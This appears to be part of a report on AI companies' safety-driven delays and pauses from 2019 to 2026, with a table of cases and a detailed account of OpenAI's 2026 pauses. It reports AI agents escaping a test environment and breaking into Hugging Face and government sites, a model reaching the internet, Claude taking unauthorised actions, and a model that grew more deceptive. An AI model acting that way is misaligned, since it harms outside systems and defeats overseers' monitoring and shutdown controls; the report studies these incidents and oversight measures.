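Public accounts do not name who made OpenAI's other known decisions to hold a model back. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then used the failures to design new tests. In August, it slowed development of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing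 cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay, but public accounts likewise do not credit the officer or the trust with it.

In one well-documented case, people could have stopped a model and did not. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's incident responders traced suspicious activity to a test of its models' hacking skills, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents in the test crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain, which reconstructed these events from OpenAI's disclosures, could not establish whether anyone had told the board committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt releases does little against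 a danger that arises during testing, especially if the people who hold that power don't hear about the danger.

Executives may also bypass a review. In the same lawsuit, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported this as something the lawyer hoped to prove, not as an established fact. The allegation still raises the question, for any review body, of who decides which models it reviews.

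A review body with no known refusals may still be effective. Product teams may have learned to finish the safeguards before they ask for approval, or the body may settle its objections in private. Dated records of what the body asked for and what the company changed in response would help distinguish it from one that approves everything.

### Concern among staff

Employees can slow a model without any formal power, because a company needs them to build it. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported that they included senior executives. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

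Reece quoted the signers as writing that society "may need the option to buy time". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not call for an immediate pause or threaten to stop work. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* records that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it was easy because the signers did not ask either company to act alone.

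Some of the signers were much more alarmed than the letter suggests. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, and wanted to spend any extra time on outside audits, better control of AI systems and research into how they work. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody at a frontier company should be working on capabilities. He answered the usual objection, that stopping alone achieves nothing because rivals carry on, by arguing that the danger is now great enough to justify stopping alone and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for the next. thezvi quotes both in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and does not yet agree with Irving, but is "a lot less confident" in that disagreement than two weeks earlier.

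It is hard to tell whether the letter slowed anything. OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown ten days later, and Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. But OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter came out, and Amodei cited that attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons he had come to favour a slower pace. The other was AI's growing part in building its own successors. The letter probably made it easier for executives to express such views in public, but there is little evidence that it delayed any model.

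Employees can also raise concerns about a particular model. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its policy. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, settles disagreements about whether to publish. This procedure can expose a problem, but it does not let the employee stop the work.

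A dispute in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff can speak. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They denied mishandling sensitive information and accused the company of dismissing them for warning of dangers (AFP, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In an open letter to the board committee and the advisory group, the three wrote that their former colleagues were now "afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny,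 *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). Public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the dismissals, but if staff are afraid to speak, the committee will hear less from the people best placed to warn it.

An employee whose objections fail can resign. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling far more capable future AI, left in 2024 and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. Neither departure led to a publicly known delay. A resignation can alert outsiders, but it removes someone who might have objected to the next model.

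In theory, the job market could slow a reckless company in a way that a single resignation cannot. If the best researchers prefer careful employers, the company will struggle to hire. The known moves don't show a clear pattern. Leike went to Anthropic, but OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro away from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its preparedness work, and at least seven OpenAI researchers left for Meta in 2025. People change jobs for money, computing power and colleagues as well as for safety. Showing that caution attracts recruits would require knowing which offers they turned down and why.

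### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei gave them three jobs: to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess whether its models and training methods are producing AI that behaves as intended. They can look at a model while the company is still training it, when a warning is most useful, but none of these jobs includes the power to hold it back.

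Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments sometimes place inside banks. Both can watch daily practice instead of relying on a report that the company has prepared, but their powers differ. Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic agreed to let them in, whereas American bank supervisors work for public agencies that can demand records by law and order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

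Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. Apollo's staff can have substantive conversations with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in first. An engineer who wants to report a rushed test to them would therefore have to do it with the company's knowledge.

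OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Its staff also point out that the assessors can use some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models. That level of access may be enough to check a narrow technical claim, such as whether a monitor catches bad behaviour, but it is poorly suited to discovering a problem that nobody has told the assessors to look for.

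Evaluators can still make a company's decision harder to defend. METR published its November review of Anthropic five days before the company declared its research threshold met, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay by the end of the month. The timing suggests that the review may have influenced Anthropic, but METR had no vote on either decision.

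## The record of delays since 2019, and how to tell what caused each

At least thirteen times since 2019, an AI company has held back a model or interrupted its training, and either the company or the press has given safety as a reason. OpenAI accounts for seven of these cases, Anthropic for four, and Microsoft and Meta for one each. Safety is clearly the best explanation for eight. In the other five, the company had another plausible reason to wait, or may never have planned an earlier release. The US government caused two further delays, both in June 2026.

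### Five tests of cause

A company's own explanation for a delay is weak evidence. If a model is late because it performs badly, the company would rather talk about caution. If tests have found something alarming, the company may prefer to say nothing. Five questions help to find the real cause:

1. Did a dated plan slip? If nobody ever set an earlier date, the months between training and release may be ordinary product work.
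2. Did the company cite a rule or a test result at the time? Outsiders can later check a named threshold or a published result. They can do much less with a general reference to safety, or with a reason that the company first gives years afterwards.
3. Did the company bear a cost? A company that gives up sales or a lead is more likely to mean what it says. But a company whose model isn't ready loses the same sales, so a cost proves little unless the model was otherwise fit to release.
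4. Was the model also too expensive to run, too weak, or short of computing power?
5. Did a government ask? If it did, the company might not have waited otherwise.

A delay can have several causes, and they can change while it lasts.

### The cases from 2019 to 2025

Where no planned date is public, the table counts from the end of training or from the day the company announced the model.

| Case | Length of hold | Reason given | Other possible explanation | How it ended |
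|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (OpenAI, 2019) | Nearly nine months | Fake or abusive text at scale | Publicity | Full release in stages |
| First Claude chatbot (Anthropic, 2022) | Mid-2022 to March 2023 | Safety research; fear of an arms race | Small company, perhaps not ready to serve the public | General release after ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022) | About seven months | Testing and safety work | Ordinary product development | General release |
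| VALL-E and VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, from 2023) | Open-ended | Voice impersonation | Research with no product planned | No public release |
| Voicebox (Meta, 2023) | Open-ended | Misuse | Research with no product planned | No public release |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, 2024) | Open-ended | Voice impersonation in an election year | Legal and reputational risk | Restricted release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | About a week | Possible help with biological weapons | None apparent | General release after more tests |
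| Open-weight model (OpenAI, 2025) | About three weeks, after an earlier slip | Tests of "high-risk areas" | Technical work; a strong new rival | Full release |

GPT-2 was a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use such systems to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It released a version about 8% of the full model's size in February, and larger ones in May and August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

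OpenAI first withheld the full GPT-2 model as a precaution against misuse, but by the end the delay was mostly an experiment in how to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* disclosed in August that more than five groups had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next size down, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said the company kept to its schedule anyway to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The delay cost OpenAI little revenue because it was not yet selling access to its language models.

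Delaying Anthropic's first chatbot appears to have cost much more. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided in the summer of 2022 to keep the model for internal safety testing, although it was far more powerful than anything he had seen. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo judges that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

The company has given two reasons for this decision. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company chose to use the model for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei has since emphasized his fear of starting an arms race more. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he called the decision "very commercially expensive" and estimated that the world "gained a few months". The two reasons are compatible, and safety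 was probably the main cause of the delay. It is harder to say how much earlier Claude would have come out otherwise, because no planned release date is public and a company of about 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway.

It is even harder to tell whether OpenAI delayed GPT-4. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it spent the months in between testing the model and making it safer. Microsoft's Bing search engine was already using the model in February. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, and companies normally spend months turning a trained model into a product, so the seven months may include a long delay or none.

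Meta and Microsoft have both held back software that copies a person's voice from a short recording. SiliconANGLE reported in June 2023 that Meta was not releasing Voicebox or its code, and that Microsoft had kept VALL-E from the public. Meta cited "the potential risks of misuse" in a statement that The Independent quoted. Microsoft calls the successor, VALL-E 2, "purely a research project" on its *VALL-E Family* page, which also mentions impersonation as a risk. If neither company meant to sell these models, withholding them sacrificed little and may not have delayed anything.

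OpenAI's Voice Engine is better evidence because the company had a plan and changed it. Edwards reported in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet* (2024) that OpenAI had intended to let developers sign up for a pilot in March 2024. OpenAI instead announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it would not release the tool widely, citing the risk of impersonation in an election year. The software clearly worked, because it had powered ChatGPT's voices since September 2023 (OpenAI, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*). Start-ups were already selling voice cloning (Fortune, 2024), so OpenAI also gave up customers to competitors.

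OpenAI's later actions also support its stated reason. In 2024 it argued that any broad release should come with a check that the original speaker had knowingly agreed. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced wider access to custom voices, but still only for eligible customers. OpenAI's current instructions to developers require a separate recording of the speaker reading a statement of consent. The hold has become a long restricted release with one of the safeguards the company had asked for.

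The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the clearest cause of the earlier cases. In mid-February 2025, days before the planned release, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the staff offered to finish the extra tests in 72 hours without sleep, and that Amodei told them to take longer and do the job properly. They worked with outside biosecurity experts for almost a week and concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic then released it slightly later than planned.

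This case passes nearly every test. A release date slipped, the worry was about a threshold named in the company's policy (ASL-3), and the model was otherwise ready. Amodei called the delay "painful" because competitors were rushing out models, and Anthropic was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round at the time. The main weakness is that the account comes from Anthropic's own people, who gave it three months later.

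### The 2025 open-weight delay, test by test

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run. OpenAI was about to release its first since GPT-2 when Altman announced in July 2025 that the company needed more time for safety tests, with no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported his explanation. The five tests give mixed answers:

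1. **Dated plan.** Altman confirmed that the launch had been due the following week, which began on 14 July. But this was the second slip, as the press headlines collected in OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* make plain. Altman had put the first one, in June, down to an unexpected research result.
2. **Rule or test result.** Altman mentioned "high-risk areas" but no threshold or result. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained why the standard was high: "This one can't be deprecated." Once people have copies of the weights, the company cannot withdraw them. On release, OpenAI reported that its researchers had deliberately retrained the model for dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and that it still fell short of the framework's High level. That shows OpenAI did serious safety work, though not that the work caused the delay.
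3. **Cost.** A second postponement was embarrassing, but OpenAI had little direct revenue to lose from a model that others could run for free.
4. **Other problems.** Other companies were going to host the model, so a shortage of computing power at OpenAI is an unlikely explanation. Weakness is harder to rule out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2 at almost the same time, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep improving its own. Clark called OpenAI's model "phenomenal", but he would hardly have said otherwise.
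5. **Government.** There is no public sign that any government asked for the delay.

OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, 18 to 22 days later than planned. Safety tests probably account for much of that delay. They do not account for the slip in June, so counting the whole wait since then as a safety delay overstates their effect.

### The 2026 cases, and the two that were not voluntary

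| Month | What stopped or waited | Who decided, and why |
|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, because of the model's hacking ability |
| June | Use of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | US government, by order |
| June | General release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | US government, by request |
| July | Staff access to an OpenAI model for long tasks | OpenAI, after failures that its tests had missed |
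| August | Some OpenAI training, and development of Astra | OpenAI, after a security incident and signs of critical hacking ability |
| September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI, after a research model gained limited internet access |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic, to meet a higher standard of security and alignment |

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers had already been using the models, so the controls interrupted access for 19 days rather than delaying a release.

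GPT-5.6 is a less clear-cut case. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence services would use such models to find weaknesses in software. The White House asked OpenAI to delay the release, and the company agreed, at first giving the model only to a limited group. After technical tests and talks with executives, the White House cleared a general release for 9 July. An executive order signed in June had called for a voluntary process in which companies share models with the government 30 days before release.

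The government had forced a competitor to take its best models offline that same month, so refusing would have been risky. Lawfare describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it "keeps the best tools" from people who need them. This suggests that OpenAI would probably have released the model sooner if left alone, so the delay should be attributed to the government, even though OpenAI had a choice.

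### Late models that nobody blamed on safety

Many AI models are late for ordinary reasons. Bloomberg Businessweek's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all fallen behind schedule on their largest models. The Information reported in December 2023 that Google had postponed Gemini's launch because the model handled some non-English requests poorly. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk had promised that xAI would release Grok 3 at the end of 2024, after training it on a new cluster of 100,000 chips, but it came out in February 2025.

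These delays are not among the thirteen, but they help in judging those because they show how often a date slips without any safety problem. If Meta had said it spent Behemoth's extra months on careful testing, outsiders would have had trouble disproving it.

### What the count supports

Eight of the cases were clearly delays for safety: GPT-2, Voice Engine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the five voluntary cases of 2026. In each, the company named a specific danger or incident, or openly moved a date, and safety explains the delay better than any technical or commercial reason. Most of the evidence for the 2026 cases still comes from the companies. Anthropic's first chatbot and OpenAI's open-weight model were probably delayed partly for safety. Nobody outside the companies knows whether GPT-4, VALL-E or Voicebox had an earlier planned release date.

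Very few of the holds have been permanent. Microsoft and Meta never released VALL-E or Voicebox to the public, but both were research projects. No company is known to have abandoned a finished general-purpose model because it was unsafe.

The delays were also short when the company had a schedule and the length is public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was delayed about a week and the open-weight model about three weeks. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause eleven days. Voice Engine is the exception, perhaps because OpenAI could keep using the technology for ChatGPT's own voices while it withheld the cloning tool. GPT-2, the first Claude and GPT-4 were each held for seven months or more, but none had an announced release date, so the holds look longer than the delay they may have caused.

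OpenAI and Anthropic made eleven of the thirteen decisions. Eight of the holds began between 2019 and 2025, and five began in 2026. The increase could be due to more dangerous models or to more disclosure, since companies now publish much more about their safety decisions than they did in 2022. Google is not on the list, although it builds frontier models and has a safety framework. It may never have held a model back for safety, or it may have done so without telling anyone.

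The largest gap in the record is delays that companies didn't announce. The public learned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been delayed only because Amodei told a journalist. Kolter said OpenAI's board committee had requested two delays. One of them could be the open-weight model's delay, or both could be missing from the table. The count is therefore good evidence that safety delays happen, but not of what share of models they affect or which company is the most careful.

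### The charge that "too dangerous to release" is publicity

Critics have long argued that calling a model dangerous advertises it. Some researchers dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for a similar model. Seven years later, some people suspected Anthropic of overhyping Mythos, according to *Anthropic might be the most powerful company in the world*. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accuses Anthropic of having used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

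Anthropic benefits commercially from looking careful. The chief executive of the insurer AIG told Bloomberg Businessweek that he chose Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and accuracy. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety saw the 2022 decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money. Such a reputation helps with hiring as well as sales.

Journalists sometimes make a company's decision not to release a system sound more dramatic than the company did. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* called VALL-E 2 "too dangerous to release" in its headline, but Microsoft had written only that VALL-E 2 was a research project with possible risks and no planned product.

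The companies' best reply to the charge that they delay releases for publicity is that some of these decisions were expensive and unannounced. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 without publicising it, and OpenAI took the consumer market in the meantime. A company looking for attention would have done better to release the chatbot. Anthropic also kept the week it spent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet private, though it was raising money at the time and a story about a dangerously powerful model might have helped.

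OpenAI gave up little by holding back GPT-2, and the model attracted a lot of attention, so this reply does not work in that case. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, instead defended the decision by arguing that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* also defended the decision, arguing that researchers must consider how people will misuse what they publish. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2, thought that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop replication.

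OpenAI gave the unreleased model to four research organisations so they could check the danger. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse" in practice. The danger was real but smaller than the early coverage suggested, which is consistent with either an honest mistake or a publicity stunt.

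A company can want both safety and publicity, so the fact that it gained attention does not show that it invented the danger. The charge that it did is most convincing when the company announces a danger, gives up nothing, and lets nobody outside test the model. Of the cases listed, Meta's announcement of Voicebox fits that description best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is among those that fit it least.

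## OpenAI's pauses of August to October 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice, released one model late and cancelled another. It published dates, test results and some of the costs, so outsiders can check in unusual detail whether its rules slowed it down.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July the company's models escaped their contained test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. This happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off.

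### The first pause

OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra, its next flagship. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

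There was reason to single out reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks and so can also teach a model to break rules to complete them. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after the attack, concluded that the models had been pursuing a high score rather than a longer-term plan. Fortune (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning.

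OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August without giving its dates. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) says that it began in July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability cannot have started the pause, because the company did not reach that finding until 6 August. At a security conference that week, before OpenAI announced the finding, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

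### The Critical threshold and its first use

On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It told the public the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the threshold, which a model reaches if it can do either of two things:

- without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, at all levels of severity;
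- invent a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model "reaches" Critical, and OpenAI acted 25 days before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security standard and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

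On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of exploiting known flaws. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and, separately, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

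Even with these results, the decision took some judgement. The first condition refers to "many" well-defended systems, but OpenAI described expert trials on one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued that two were too few.

### How late Astra was

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause delayed those versions but not Astra itself. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

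OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. The model was generally available for most purposes, but only a small group of testers received its full hacking functions, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

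No planned release date is public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the release had slipped "a certain number of weeks". The spokesperson attributed the delay to the stop after the Hugging Face attack and to extra time to make the launch safe.

The known dates allow a rough estimate. OpenAI disclosed the attack around 21 July, and Astra came out 44 days later. If the model had been ready to launch on the day of the disclosure, the slip would be a little over six weeks. That is unlikely, since GPT-5.6 had only reached general release on 9 July. At the other end, if the two-week pause held Astra up for its full length and the later safety work added nothing, the slip would be 14 days. The spokesperson said that the later work did add time. Suppose that half of the 27 days between 7 August and the release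 were extra, and that they did not overlap with the pause. Then

14 + 13.5 = 27.5 days.

A reasonable estimate is therefore about four weeks, within a range of two to six.

The delay appears to have been OpenAI's own decision. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release.

### What OpenAI says the August measures cost

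OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not say how much money this cost, but it estimated that monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens during reinforcement learning and testing as well as when customers use the model.

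This is much less than 20% of all the company's computing power. If monitored inference took up 30% of OpenAI's computing, for example, the monitors would add

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6% of the total.

The real share is not public. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes the figure as a 20% increase in computing overhead during development, which probably makes the burden sound larger than it is. But the expense continued after the pause, as OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers, eWeek reported.

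The pause also delayed work. On 18 August, "a significant number" of Astra jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so research on making the model more capable presumably waited longer. OpenAI could have used the chips for other jobs in the meantime, but the researchers lost time on their planned work.

### Anthropic's argument that it did not need to pause

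Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic took the view that its most capable models would not require one if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to stop.

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Its model Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had moved teams to security work, and they had to meet set security criteria before returning to their previous work.

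Anthropic's argument depended on a condition that did not hold for all of its work with its models. The incidents involved models that testers had deliberately run without their normal hacking safeguards, and in one case an outside test environment had internet access by mistake. OpenAI's defence has the same gap. The company believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July attack, but it had turned them off for the test. Strong safeguards are a good reason to keep working only when they are on, and companies have to turn some of them off to find out what a model can do.

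### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training got onto the live internet through a configuration error. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Under a rule OpenAI set in August for its most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of these, the company missed its own standard by about two hours.

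OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the halt to its other most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its explanation. The company's safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough to do, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use until it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break its own defences.

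The company later said this pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI decided on the wider halt hours after disclosing on 25 September that it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. If the wider halt began that day, it lasted six days.

OpenAI has said that this pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but no publicly available figure supports the claim. The pause held up research on future models, while OpenAI kept expanding what it offered customers. On 22 September the company added safety information for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. A week later it added a line of always-on agents.

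Several of the later changes address what went wrong in September. The call for documented safety cases from OpenAI came on 28 September, during the pause. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company had teams of its own models trying to escape from the training environment. Its central shutdown system now also stops frontier research models if the system itself becomes unavailable. OpenAI does not claim that the environment is impossible to breach, and it said in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

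### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, attributed the decision to weak alignment results. The model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

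This appears to be the first time an AI company has publicly cancelled the planned release of a general-purpose model because of its safety results. Together with Anthropic's partial pause, it raises the number of known safety delays since 2019 from thirteen to fifteen. Customers may have noticed little difference, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If that model replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. In its November account, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among models it had held back because it needed more time.

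### What the framework caused and what the incidents caused

In its August announcement, OpenAI gave the July attack and the Astra finding as joint reasons for slowing down. According to the system card, which separates the two more clearly, the company put strict controls on training and testing after the attack. After the Astra finding, it also encrypted the model's weights, monitored all the model's tool use, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

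| What OpenAI did | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or go online | July | July attack |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | July or August | July attack, perhaps with the Astra finding |
| Stopped Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | From 7 August | Framework |
| Held its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
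| Limited access to Astra's advanced hacking functions | From 3 September | Framework |
| Paused training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | September breach |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Poor alignment results |

The framework would probably have stopped some work even without the July attack, because Astra's test results would still have arrived in early August and the rule would have required safeguards during development. But the pause might have been much shorter. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders decide which safeguards are sufficient, and before July the company relied heavily on isolated test environments. The attack showed that isolation alone could not contain its models. Without that lesson, the leaders might have accepted weaker protections for Astra.

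The attack would probably have caused most of the delay even if OpenAI had had no framework. The company would still have had to rebuild its test environments, which it began doing before it reached any conclusion about Astra.

The framework could not have prevented the July attack, the worst known incident, either. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated it only High, so the framework's strictest rule did not apply and OpenAI was not required to have safeguards when testing it internally. The other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated.

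The September pause is harder to classify. If the research model was also at the Critical level, the framework required adequate safeguards throughout its training, and a failed safeguard was arguably a reason to stop. But OpenAI attributed the pause to the failure of its safety case and did not mention a threshold. The hold on the largest run also went beyond the framework, because OpenAI wanted stronger evidence of alignment before continuing, and the framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities more than its alignment.

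### Restraint or repair

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. OpenAI's response to the Astra finding fits that description well. The company acted on a suspicion, announced it before anyone outside could have known, and delayed its most valuable new product while its closest rival said no pause was necessary.

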